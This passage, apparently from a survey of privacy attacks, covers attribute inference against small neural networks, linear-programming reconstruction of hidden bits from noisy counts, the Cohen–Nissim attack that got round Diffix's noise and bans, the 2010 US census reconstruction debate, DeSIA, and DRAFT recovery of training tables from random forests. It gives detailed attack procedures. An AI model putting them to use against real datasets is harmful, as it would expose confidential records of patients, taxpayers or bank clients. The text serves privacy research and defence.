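The target models were small neural networks with three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. Besides the census and hospital data, the tests used the Adult table, the older census extract of 35,222 people in which high earners are mostly married. Its correlations were not altered, so it is the most realistic of the three tests. The figures below, from the single-attribute search, are the percentage of correct answers within the chosen subset. The last two columns are for attackers who used imputation instead of the model and chose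 their own subsets.

| Share attacked | Census, label-only | Texas, label-only | Adult, label-only | Adult, imputation from matching data | Adult, imputation from mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 61.2 | 61.5 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
| Half | 67.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 | 69.7 |
| A quarter | 70.8 | 64.7 | 74.9 | 79.8 | 63.9 |
| A tenth | 72.9 | 69.7 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 65.2 |

The nested search raised accuracy on a tenth of the Adult table to 86.8 per cent, but did slightly worse than the single-attribute search on the census data. On the Texas data it reached 100 per cent for the most exposed 1 per cent of records, compared with 66 to 68 per cent for the most exposed 5 per cent. One of the attributes in that search was the diagnosis on admission, and anyone could infer a patient's sex from some diagnoses, such as those connected with childbirth, without using a model.

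The census results are close to what a rule of thumb would achieve. Half the people in each state had high incomes and half were single, so a planted correlation of *c* means that a share (1 + |*c*|)/2 of them fit the rule "high earners are married and everyone else is single". The rule is right for 62.5 per cent of people over all 51 states and 74 per cent over the five states with the strongest correlations, compared with 61.2 and 72.9 per cent for the label-only attack. As on the Adult table, the rule needs no queries, so the model was useful only for finding the states where the rule works best.

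### Imputation with the wrong data

Jayaraman and Evans found that imputation does about as well as most attacks, which appears to leave little reason to worry about the model. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz reply that imputation does well only if the attacker's auxiliary records closely match the training data, which an outsider can't arrange. They tested two kinds of mismatch on the Adult table.

The first was in the proportion of people with the value that the researchers labelled positive, which was 52 per cent in the training data. When only 10 or 20 per cent of the auxiliary records had that value, imputation did worse, even with 5,000 auxiliary records, than the attacks, which scored about 70 per cent. Imputation beat the attacks only when the proportion in the auxiliary records was close to that in the training data.

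In the second mismatch, the auxiliary data had the right overall correlation, about −0.44, but the same correlation in every occupation. In the real table, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to −0.55 across occupations. Imputation did worse than the attacks in three of the five occupations with stronger correlations than the table as a whole (clerical work, professional work and technical support).

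The reply is convincing for an attribute on which no public statistics exist. It is weaker for marital status, since an attacker who thought a category contained 10 per cent of adults when it really contains half could look up the right figure and reweight the data. Even with matching data, imputation did no better on the most exposed tenth of the Adult records than the attack, which used no auxiliary records (see the table above).

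### Scoring individual records

Ranking groups is of little help to an attacker who has only one person's record. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, therefore build an artificial group for each target. They make 2,000 synthetic neighbours by randomly changing a few of the target's known attributes, query the model about each neighbour with every possible hidden value, and compute the group's angle. The synthetic neighbours have no true outcomes, so the method assigns them outcomes based on the model's predictions.

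On the Adult table, accuracy was about 83 per cent in the quarter of records with the largest angles, compared with about 70 per cent overall. The score hardly helped on the census data, where accuracy in the top quarter was 70 per cent for the confidence-score attack (66 per cent overall) and 74 per cent for the label-only attack (70 per cent overall). Kabir, Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails there and suspect that the synthetic neighbours were poor. The method also needs many queries. With a yes/no attribute, each target takes 4,000, so scoring everyone in the Adult table would take about 141 million.

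The 83 per cent should also be compared with a baseline. Women make up a third of the same table, and the label-only attack on an earlier neural network was correct for 85.9 per cent of them. An attacker who picked the women would have had more targets and a slightly higher success rate. Picking them relies on hindsight, but most women in the table are single, so always answering "single" would probably have done about as well without any model. The same objection applies to the nested search's 86.8 per cent.

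Kabir, Sultana and colleagues propose a different measure, neighbourhood similarity, for data holders, who know the true values. It is the share of a record's real neighbours that have the same hidden value as the record. Neighbours must have the same outcome and differ only moderately in their known attributes. A record counts as vulnerable if its hidden value is more common among its neighbours than in the whole table. Ana would count as vulnerable because most readmitted patients of her age who take many medicines have diabetes, while Dev would count as safe if most readmitted patients like him don't have diabetes.

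This measure predicts well whose values an attacker will infer, even though it uses neither the model nor the attack. For neural networks, its predictions matched the label-only attack's results on 98 to 99 per cent of records and the confidence-score attack's on 88 to 97 per cent. Agreement was as high for gradient-boosted trees. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues conclude that a record's risk depends mainly on the data and only slightly on the model or the attack.

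The counts suggest a narrower conclusion, that the measure agrees with the label-only attack because the two follow almost the same rule. In the experiments on the Texas data, the correlation between sex and outcome was 0.4, so guessing sex from the outcome alone is right for exactly 35,000 of the 50,000 patients. The measure marked exactly 35,000 as vulnerable. In the census data, where guessing from the outcome is again right for 35,000, it marked 35,023. A record's neighbours can differ from it in up to four categorical attributes but must have the same outcome, so "more common among the neighbours" means nearly the same as "more common among people with this outcome", which is close to the rule the label-only attack uses.

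The data predict an attack's success less well when the attack departs from the rule. Agreement fell to 78 per cent for the confidence-score attack on a random forest, and to 73 per cent for an older attack from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). The measure is also little help in identifying which people an attacker could single out, because it marks 70 per cent of the table as vulnerable.

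### Memorised records or strong local patterns

For the subsets selected using the angle, most of the evidence suggests that inference relies on patterns rather than memorisation. The angle measures how the model treats a whole group, the census accuracies match a rule about groups, and Mehnaz and colleagues found that their attacks worked equally well on people outside the training set.

In another experiment, Kabir, Sultana and colleagues chose 100 census records at random, changed each one's neighbourhood so that half the neighbours were married and half single, and trained a new model each time. The confidence-score attack then inferred marital status correctly for 51 of the 100 people and the label-only attack for 49, about what guessing would achieve. If the models had memorised these people's own values, changing the neighbours should not have protected them. But with a sample of only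 100, a result of 51 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 61 per cent, which could occur if the models had memorised roughly one target in five. And because the targets were chosen at random, few of them would have been unusual people like Dev, whose records a model is most likely to memorise.

A direct test would apply the same selection rule to people outside the training set and compare the two accuracies. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* measures the risk to training data this way. The accuracies reported for the chosen subsets cover only training records, so we can't rule out that the most exposed tenth of the Adult table includes some memorised records.

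An attacker can use signs of memorisation to judge which guesses to trust. Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, attacked models that fill gaps in electricity readings from homes and other buildings. The attacker hides part of a series and asks both the target model and a reference model to fill it in. The reference model never saw the private data but performs about as well in general. If the target model's error is much smaller, the series was probably in its training data. The attacker also infers whether the hidden part contains a peak in consumption, which might show when someone was at home. These inferences had a precision of 78 per cent overall and 90 per cent for series with strong signs of having been in the training data.

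The attacker needs the true readings to compute the membership signal, because they have to measure both models' errors. Against a real target, they would have to compute the signal from readings they already have, then apply it to the readings they want to infer. Someone with part of a household's records could do this.

Membership inference and attribute inference can flag different people as at risk. When Golob and colleagues tested both on released tables, the results differed for about a third of records. An audit based on group patterns would therefore miss many of the people whom a membership test exposes, and vice versa.

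### Balancing the training data

*RAPID* (2026), which proposes a risk measure for synthetic tables, recommends that data holders who use differential privacy also measure attribute risk for each record, since the guarantee doesn't cover population patterns. Both Kabir papers go beyond measurement and change the training data to weaken these patterns.

The balanced-correlation defence, from *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, removes records until the correlation is as weak in every group as it was in the weakest one. If diabetes and readmission are strongly correlated in 4051 but not in 4055, the clinic removes the records of some patients in 4051 who fit the pattern. In the census data, this reduced the gap between the confidence-score attack's accuracy on men and on women from 12.5 points to 2.1. The model's accuracy changed by less than one point for either sex, even though it trained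 on two-thirds of the original records.

Across the 51 states, the gap between the most and least exposed fell from 22.9 points to 10.9, and accuracy in the most exposed state fell from 73.8 to 62.9 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, because with at most 1,000 people per state, chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest of 51 equally exposed states. *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) similarly warns that simple estimates can overstate the differences between groups in membership tests. More fundamentally, the defence makes groups equally exposed, which protects people only if the least exposed group was fairly safe to begin with.

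The subset-training defence from the 2026 paper, called VESL, uses neighbourhood similarity to label each record as vulnerable or not. It then divides the training data into five subsets with equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable records for each hidden value, repeating records where there are too few. The data holder trains a model on each subset and averages the five models' weights. Doing this for five random divisions produces five averaged models, which answer queries by majority vote. A stricter version answers each query with one of the five averaged models, chosen at random.

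The table gives the results for the majority-vote version and the label-only attack, in per cent.

| | Census | Texas | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, ordinary training | 79.4 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| Model's accuracy, sensitive column deleted | 78.5 | 76.6 | 82.0 |
| Model's accuracy, VESL | 76.4 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| Attack's accuracy, ordinary training | 69.8 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Attack's accuracy, VESL | 35.1 | 55.3 | 65.8 |
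| Imputation without the model | 65.8 | 69.0 | 66.3 |

VESL lowers the model's accuracy by between 3 and 5 points. Deleting the sensitive column lowers it less on all three datasets, and leaves the attacker with no entry to vary. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues answer that deletion isn't always feasible, and that models trained with VESL still learn from the column. They also found that VESL made the models' error rates more similar for people with different hidden values. A clinic that needs neither benefit would do better to delete the column.

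The attack's 35.1 per cent accuracy on the census data makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse every answer and be right 64.9 per cent of the time. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues point out that this is still slightly less accurate than imputation, but reversing the answers, unlike imputation, requires no auxiliary records.

They also report that VESL stops an attacker from finding the exposed records. But on the Adult table, the attacks were still correct for 74 to 75 per cent of the people in the quarter with the largest angles, compared with 63 to 66 per cent of people overall. Choosing targets by angle therefore raised the attacker's accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points.

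## Solving for many records at once from published counts

An attacker can use published counts to set up one system of equations, with everyone's hidden values as the unknowns, and solve for them together, whereas an attacker who picks out the most exposed records still infers each hidden value separately.

### Three counts and four patients

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev are the clinic's only patients, and the clinic wants to keep secret which of them smoke. It publishes three counts:

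- Two of the patients over 25 smoke.
- One of the readmitted patients smokes.
- Two of the patients who take an even number of medicines smoke.

None of the counts names anyone, but an attacker who knows the patients' ages, outcomes and medicines can work out whom each one covers. Everyone except Dev is over 25, everyone except Carla was readmitted, and everyone except Ben takes an even number of medicines (Ana takes six, Carla and Dev none). Writing 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker, the attacker has

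$$b_{Ana}+b_{Ben}+b_{Carla}=2,\qquad b_{Ana}+b_{Ben}+b_{Dev}=1,\qquad b_{Ana}+b_{Carla}+b_{Dev}=2.$$

No single equation determines anyone's value, but subtracting the second from the first gives $b_{Carla}-b_{Dev}=1$, which is possible only if Carla smokes and Dev doesn't. It then follows from the third equation that Ana smokes, and from the first that Ben doesn't. Three equations are enough to determine all four unknowns here, which would usually take four, because each unknown has to be 0 or 1.

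### How much noise is enough?

The clinic could add noise to its counts. Dinur and Nissim's 2003 paper shows how much it would need, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the two main results. Each of the $n$ people has known attributes $z_j$ and a hidden bit $b_j$. A question $q$ asks how many people with certain known attributes have the hidden value:

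$$q=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varphi(z_j)\,b_j,$$

where $\varphi(z_j)$ is 1 if the question covers person $j$ and 0 if it doesn't.

In the first result, the attacker asks about every possible group of the $n$ people, which takes $2^n$ questions, and then finds any list of bits consistent with all the answers. If every answer is within $\alpha n$ of the truth, this list matches all but at most $4\alpha n$ of the hidden bits. With 1,000 patients and answers that are off by up to 50, the attacker recovers at least 800 bits correctly.

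The attacker rejects any list that is wrong about more than 200 of the 1,000 patients. Such a list must mark more than 100 smokers as non-smokers, or more than 100 non-smokers as smokers. In the first case, one of the questions covered exactly those smokers. The true count for that group is over 100, so the published answer is over 50. The list implies a count of 0, which is more than 50 away from the published answer, so the attacker rejects it. The other case works the same way. The attacker doesn't need to know which question rules out a bad list, because the attacker asks them all. Nobody could carry out this attack, because it requires $2^{1000}$ questions, a number with 302 digits.

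In the second result, the attacker asks only a fixed multiple of $n$ questions, each about a random group. If every answer is within $E$ of the truth, the attacker very probably gets at most a constant times $E^2$ bits wrong. This guarantee is useful only if $E$ is well below $\sqrt n$, since otherwise it allows as many mistakes as there are people.

The square arises because mistakes partly cancel. If a list is wrong about $d$ people, a random question covers about half of them. Some of those mistakes raise the list's count and others lower it, so the count is typically off by about $\sqrt d/2$, or by more if most of the mistakes go the same way. For example, a list that is wrong about 400 of 10,000 people typically gives counts that are off by about 10. If the published answers are all within 2 of the truth, a list whose counts are within 2 of the published answers can be off by at most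 4, so a few questions are enough to reject the list with 400 mistakes. A fixed multiple of $n$ questions eliminates all the bad lists, even though there are exponentially many.

Suppose the answers can be off by 100, which is $\sqrt{10{,}000}$. A list made by flipping coins gets about 5,000 people wrong, but its counts are typically off by about 35, so the attacker can't tell it from the true list.

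Random sampling introduces errors of about the same size. If the clinic discarded half its patients at random, counted the rest and doubled the results, the published counts would be off by roughly $\sqrt n$, or somewhat more if there were very many of them. No attacker could then recover the discarded patients' values. But as *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* points out, the counts still aren't private, because they may reveal everything about the patients in the sample.

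### Linear programming

Even with few questions, checking every list of 10,000 bits would take far too long. The second attack therefore lets each unknown be any number between 0 and 1. Finding values that fit the answers is then a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. The attacker then rounds each value to 0 or 1. In the four-patient example, 1, 0, 1, 0 is still the only solution even when fractions are allowed.

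A later version, by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar, doesn't require a limit on the error of every answer. If $a_q$ is the published answer to question $q$, the attacker solves

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_q\Big|a_q-\sum_{i\in q}x_i\Big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_i\le 1,$$

where $x_i$ is the guess for person $i$. The attack can succeed even if a quarter of the answers are wildly wrong.

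The questions must divide people up in enough different ways, but they don't have to be perfectly random. Counts of people who share several attributes, such as blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, work well, but a plain histogram doesn't because each person appears in only one bar. The counts can come from a statistics office or from a random forest, which can store counts of its training records.

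### Reconstructing bank loans through Diffix

Diffix, a product of the company Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a database and answers an unlimited number of counting questions, adding a little noise to each answer. An attacker can't average the noise away by repeating a question, because the same question always gets the same noise. Each condition in a question also adds a layer of noise with a standard deviation of 1. A question that picks out a random group by listing 500 clients therefore gets 500 layers, with a combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. According to the theory, stopping the efficient attack requires noise that grows with $\sqrt n$.

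Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, got round this by selecting a random-looking group with a single condition based on arithmetic on the client numbers. One question, for example, covered a client if the third decimal digit of (2 × client number)<sup>0.7</sup> was less than 5. The result is 414.562 for client 2744, who is included, and 414.668 for client 2745, who is not. They produced 3,500 different questions by changing the constants.

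Cohen and Nissim carried out the attack during a competition in which Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for breaking its system, Diffix. The database held 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to learn which loans had a particular status. They attacked four ranges of client numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4, and the linear program correctly determined whether each of the 455 loans had that status.

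Cohen and Nissim simulated attacks on 100 records to find out how much noise would have been enough. With 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99 per cent when the noise had a standard deviation of 5, and below 95 per cent at 7. At a standard deviation of 4, the attack needed 1,150 questions to pass 95 per cent accuracy and 2,050 to pass 99, so limiting the number of questions would also have helped. Each linear program took less than four seconds on a laptop.

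In another simulation, the attacker didn't know the client numbers. In the chosen range, 12 of the 100 possible numbers belonged to real clients. The attack found 11 of those 12 and flagged no others.

Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes how Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got past the ban when attacking a database of taxi rides. They used the latitude of the pickup point, which Diffix didn't treat as identifying because many rides listed it as zero. But within a small set of rides chosen by distance, every latitude was different, and its last digits were essentially random. The attack inferred whether passengers paid by cash or card with more than 95 per cent accuracy. It also recovered about 90 per cent of social security numbers in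 full by solving for one digit at a time.

Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions. In a later version, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), an analyst can no longer specify which people a count includes.

### The 2010 US census

People who use census tables can't choose which statistics the Census Bureau publishes, but the Bureau published more than 150 billion from the 2010 census. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, describes the Bureau's own attack on these statistics as the only documented success of linear reconstruction against real ones that the publisher had fixed in advance.

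*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. These contain about 5 billion independent statistics on 309 million people, or roughly 16 per person. The attack solved for each resident's sex, age, race and ethnicity, block by block. A census block, the smallest area the Bureau reports on, may have only one resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau had swapped some households between areas to protect them, so a perfect reconstruction would recover the swapped records, not the original ones.

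Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables. Abowd and colleagues had been looking into a similar concern since early 2019. For each block, they solved a second problem to find how much two sets of records could differ while both fitting the tables. For 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits when age is grouped into 38 bands. Across the whole country, no alternative solution can differ in more than about 20 per cent of records. An attacker can check all this from published data. Removing just two of the 34 sets of tables reduces the number of people in blocks with a single solution by 14.3 million.

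One of these blocks, in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents. One table shows that only one man there is aged 67 to 69, another shows that one white man is in that age band, and a third shows that the block has no Hispanic residents. Anyone who knows the man's age and address can work out the race and ethnicity on his census record.

### Does the reconstruction beat guessing?

In 2021 the Census Bureau reported that 46.48 per cent of its reconstructed records matched someone on the same block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) estimated how many matches would occur by chance. They filled simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and found that a random age and sex combination matched someone on the block 52.6 per cent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common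 race and ethnicity on their block would be right for 77.8 per cent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives a match rate of 40.9 per cent, so they concluded that the reconstruction did little better than chance.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation lets many guesses match the same person, whereas their method uses each real record only once. The comparison also looks different for small blocks. Ruggles and Van Riper report that in blocks with fewer than ten people, random guessing got age and sex right only 2.6 per cent of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20 per cent on all four characteristics. They point out that most of the Bureau's errors there could come from exact age, which the block tables mostly give only in bands. Abowd and colleagues match 91.9 per cent of all reconstructed records to the true responses when they use the 38 age bands instead of exact ages.

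They also tested whether an attacker could link the reconstructed records to named people. The attacker starts with a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages, finds the matching reconstructed records and reads off race and ethnicity. One version used commercial marketing data from around 2010, and the other used an ideal list taken from the census itself. They compared the attack with two simpler methods, always guessing the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's mix.

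Each of the "isolated people" in the table lives in a block with only one solution, is the only person there of their sex and age band, and does not have the block's most common race and ethnicity. The figures are the percentage of attempted inferences that were correct.

| Source of the inference | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, ideal list | Isolated people, commercial list | Isolated people, ideal list |
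|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Most common combination | 45.9 | 76.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Random guess from the block's mix | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 20.2 |

Ruggles and Van Riper were right that guessing does about as well as the attack for the population as a whole, and with the commercial list guessing does slightly better. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that guessing the majority race is not an attack, because census data are meant to allow it. Abowd and colleagues agree, since anyone could make the same guess about a resident who never answered the census.

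They argue that the breach concerns the isolated people, whose race and ethnicity an attacker could not have inferred if their own responses had been missing from the tables. There are about 3.4 million of them. With the ideal list, the attack matched 2.4 million and was right about 2.3 million. The household swapping left the other 1 million or so without a match. With the commercial list, the attack was right about 560,000.

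These figures don't show exactly how confident an attacker could be. Abowd and colleagues used the true responses to identify the people who differed from their neighbours, which also guarantees that the majority guess will nearly always fail. A real attacker would have to pick these people out from the reconstructed records and would sometimes be misled by a swapped household, so the precision of the resulting list could be lower than 95 per cent.

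The critics also doubt that anyone would attempt such an attack. Ruggles and Van Riper note that age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere, and *It's None of Their Damn Business* reports no documented case of an outsider using the census to reveal an identified person's responses. Abowd and colleagues answer that other published tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they didn't test this. For the 2020 census the Bureau switched to differential privacy, which cut precision on the isolated people to about 22 per cent when tested on the 2010 data. Swapping half of all households still left precision at about 77 per cent.

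### Ranking the records that might be right

When several sets of records fit a block's tables, an attacker can look for records that appear in most of those sets. *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2023) does this in three steps.

1. Start with a table of random rows and adjust it until its counts are close to the published ones.
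2. Repeat this many times, with different random choices.
3. Rank the rows by how often they appear in the resulting tables.

If each run drew a table with probability equal to its chance of being the true one, a row's frequency across runs would estimate the probability that the row is real. Dick and colleagues have no proof that their method draws tables this way, but rows near the top of the ranking were much more likely to be correct.

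They tested the attack on one census tract from each of the 50 states. A tract is a group of blocks, usually with between 1,200 and 8,000 residents. Because the real responses are confidential, they used an artificial file the Bureau had made to resemble them. When the attack didn't have to recover each person's block, more than 90 per cent of the rows it submitted were correct, even when it submitted half as many rows as the tract had distinct rows.

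Dick and colleagues also compared the attack with a very strong guessing method. They split each tract in half at random, computed the published counts from one half, and used the rows in the other half as guesses. The attack did worse than these guesses when it started from random rows, but better when it started from the guessed rows. The counts therefore reveal more than an attacker could learn from a sample of the same neighbourhood. The attack did better than guesses based on the county, state or nation even when it started from random rows.

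In data from another census survey, with 16 to 21 columns, counts covering only two columns at a time were enough to reconstruct rows. Even across the whole ranking, more than 80 per cent of the rows were correct.

A ranking is less useful than the proof, in the Bureau's attack, that only one solution exists. The attacker learns from it which rows to trust most, but not whether the first hundred are 95 per cent correct or 60 per cent. To find out, the attacker would have to check some of them against another source.

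### When there are fewer counts than people

If a data holder publishes only one statistic for every four people, a huge number of different tables will usually fit those statistics, so an attacker who picks one learns little about any particular person. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) show in *DeSIA* that an attacker who targets one person at a time can still do well.

The attacker knows everything about the target except one sensitive attribute, and knows that nobody else in the data shares the target's known attributes. The attacker uses a solver to find a table that fits the published counts and includes the target, then rules out the sensitive value the target has in that table and runs the solver again. If no table fits any more, the first value must be correct. This can work even if almost every other entry in the table remains uncertain.

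If another value is possible, the attacker estimates which is more likely. They build 20,000 simulated tables from similar people plus the target, giving the target a random sensitive value each time, and compute the same counts from each table. They then train a logistic regression to predict the target's value from the counts and apply it to the published counts. Changing the target's value changes some counts by one, which is hard to notice in a count of 500 people but easier in a count of five.

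Mao and colleagues tested the attack on the same artificial census file that Dick and colleagues used. The sensitive attribute was whether a person was Hispanic, and they replaced its values with coin flips so that the attack could not infer them from general patterns. They measured success by the AUC, which is the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a random person labeled Hispanic than to a random person labeled non-Hispanic. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

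| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| DeSIA | 0.75 |
| Dick and colleagues' method, starting from similar people's records | 0.64 |
| The Census Bureau's method | 0.63 |

For the two reconstruction methods, Mao and colleagues generated 100 tables that fit the counts as well as possible and took a majority vote on the target's value.

The difference was greater for the most exposed people. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, DeSIA detected 14 per cent of those with the value, while the other attacks detected almost no one. Among 1,000 targets split evenly between the two values, the attacker would correctly name about 70 people and wrongly name fewer than one on average. Many of the people detected were those whose value the solver could prove. When Mao and colleagues excluded everyone in that group, DeSIA's AUC fell to 0.67 and its detection rate to 6 per cent.

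The attack worked less well on a second census survey with less informative counts, but it still did better than the others. It also did better than them when Mao and colleagues added noise to the counts.

Mao and colleagues gave the attacker a good deal of help in their test, using a tenth of each large census block as the private data and letting the attacker build the simulated tables from the other nine-tenths. The attacker needs a new set of simulations for every target, and gains nothing from inferring other people's values. An attacker who has a long list of names but not those people's other attributes could not use DeSIA, but could still try to reconstruct the records.

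## Solving for a training table from a trained model

Trained models can contain counts like those that statistics offices release. A decision tree sorts records with a series of yes/no tests, such as "under 30?" and "diabetes?", until each record reaches an end point, or leaf, that determines the prediction. Common software also stores how many training records of each class passed through every point (node) in the tree. Suppose the clinic trains a tree on Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev alone, and one leaf covers patients under 30 who have diabetes. The stored counts show that only one patient reached that leaf, and that this patient was readmitted. Carla and Dev are the only patients under 30, and only Dev was readmitted, so anyone who knows the patients' ages and outcomes can tell that Dev has diabetes and Carla doesn't.

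One tree seldom reveals this much about a larger table. But a random forest may have a hundred trees, each of which divides the same records differently, and the true table has to match the counts in all of them.

### Four records and two trees

In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Julien Ferry and three co-authors turn this into an attack called DRAFT. The attacker has the trees and their counts, which the popular library scikit-learn saves by default, and knows the number of records and the possible values of each field.

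The example is a table of four records, each with four yes/no fields and a class. The first tree shows that both class-0 records have a 0 in fields 2 and 3. The second tree shows that one class-1 record has a 0 in field 2 and the other has a 1. The order of the rows doesn't matter, so the attacker can label the record with the 1 as record 3. A question mark means that these facts don't determine the cell's value, and the true value follows in brackets.

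| Record | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? (0) | 0 | 0 | ? (1) | 0 |
| 2 | ? (1) | 0 | 0 | ? (0) | 0 |
| 3 | ? (0) | 1 | ? (0) | ? (0) | 1 |
| 4 | ? (1) | 0 | ? (1) | ? (1) | 1 |

To fill in more cells, the attacker has to match the records in one tree to those in another. Suppose some tree shows that one class-1 record has a 1 in field 3, while the other has a 0 in field 3 and a 1 in field 2. The second must be record 3, because record 4 has a 0 in field 2. So record 3 has a 0 in field 3 and record 4 has a 1. This is easy with four records, but nobody could do it by hand for a hundred records and a hundred trees.

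### The constraint program

DRAFT gives the job to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions. The unknowns are $x_{ki}$, the value (0 or 1) of field $i$ in record $k$, and $y_{tvkc}$, the number of times record $k$ reaches leaf $v$ of tree $t$ as a member of class $c$. If $n_{tvc}$ is the stored count, the two main conditions are

$$\sum_k y_{tvkc}=n_{tvc}\quad\text{for every tree, leaf and class,}$$

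$$y_{tvkc}\ge 1\;\Rightarrow\;x_{ki}=1\ \text{for } i\in\Phi_v^{+}\ \text{and}\ x_{ki}=0\ \text{for } i\in\Phi_v^{-}.$$

The first condition makes the right number of records reach each leaf. The second lets a record reach leaf $v$ only if it passes every test on the path there, where $\Phi_v^{+}$ and $\Phi_v^{-}$ are the fields that must be 1 and 0, respectively. Other conditions give each record exactly one class and rule out impossible combinations, such as a person with two marital statuses.

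Most developers train each tree on its own random sample of the records, a practice known as bootstrap sampling or bagging. With 100 records, each sample consists of 100 draws with replacement, so a typical tree misses about 37 records and counts others twice or more. The attacker no longer knows whom the counts cover, and many more tables fit. DRAFT therefore looks for the likeliest one by solving

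$$\max\ \sum_t\sum_k\sum_b q_{tkb}\,\log p_b,$$

where $q_{tkb}$ is 1 if tree $t$ used record $k$ exactly $b$ times, and $p_b$ is the probability of that happening. The probabilities are about 0.37 for $b=0$, 0.37 for $b=1$ and 0.18 for $b=2$, so a table that needs the same record six times in most trees scores badly. Without bagging, each tree uses every record once, and the attacker just needs a table that fits.

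### Is the problem too hard to solve?

Finding a training table that fits a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof converts 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a forest. Each clause becomes a tree, with counts chosen so that one record in any table that fits must encode a solution to the puzzle.

This protects the data very little, because the proof is about the hardest possible forests. The trees in an ordinary forest repeat much of the same information, so the solver can eliminate most values early. Deeper trees can make the attack faster. On records of credit-card customers, with 100 trees and no bagging, the solver averaged 6,040 seconds when the trees had at most four levels of tests, and found nothing in two of five attempts. With no limit on depth, which is scikit-learn's default, it averaged 165 seconds and always succeeded.

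For now, a large training set is a better protection. On criminal records from Florida, the average reconstruction time rose from 84 seconds for 100 training records to about two hours for 1,500, still without errors. The time grew roughly as the number of records to the power 1.7. If that continued, 100,000 records would take about three and a half months. For the credit data the power was 2.4, and the same extrapolation gives about 65 years, though faster solvers would shorten both times.

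### Results with and without bagging

The main tests used random samples of 100 records from three datasets: the Florida records (called COMPAS), the Adult census extract and the credit data, with 15, 20 and 22 yes/no fields respectively. Ferry and colleagues trained forests of 1 to 100 trees. They matched each reconstructed row to a real one to minimise the total number of differences, then counted the share of cells that were wrong. Their baseline is an attacker who fills in the cells at random. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) reports that baseline's error for the same datasets, and the table includes it. The last two columns are for scikit-learn's default forests, which have 100 trees of unlimited depth.

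| Dataset | Cells wrong, random guessing | Average solving time, no bagging | Attempts that found no table, with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 21% | 101 s | 0 of 5 |
| Adult | 25% | 196 s | 1 of 5 |
| Credit | 26% | 165 s | 4 of 5 |

Without bagging, the error fell to zero on all three datasets once the trees were deep enough. With bagging, which is also a scikit-learn default, the error fell as the forest grew but then levelled off. Even with many trees, the attack recovered only about 90 to 95 per cent of the cells on average. That average excludes attempts that found nothing within five hours, which were most of the attempts on the credit data.

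The 90 to 95 per cent accuracy with bagging also needs a better baseline than random guessing, which gets 74 to 79 per cent of the cells right. Someone who knew which values are common would do better than that, but the study doesn't measure how much better, so it isn't clear how much the attacker learns beyond general patterns. Without bagging, the attack reproduces 100 rows without an error, which knowledge of the population alone could not do.

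Bagging helps because it hides which records each tree used. When the researchers supplied the solver with that information, it recovered nearly everything.

In other experiments, the attacker already knew part of the table. Knowing some columns reduced the error in the others, but knowing some rows barely helped with the remaining rows. An attacker who already has everyone's age and postcode is therefore better placed to reconstruct the rest than one who has a few complete records.

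Releasing several models trained on the same data helps the attacker too. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) applies DRAFT to up to 200 trees drawn from a Rashomon set, a collection of models that are about equally accurate. The attack made fewer errors when the trees differed more from one another.

### When many tables fit

A single decision tree is usually consistent with far too many tables for an attacker to identify the right one. Gambs, Gmati and Hurfin suggested in 2012 that the attacker could instead record every value each cell might still have, producing a probabilistic dataset. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to other models simple enough for a person to read.

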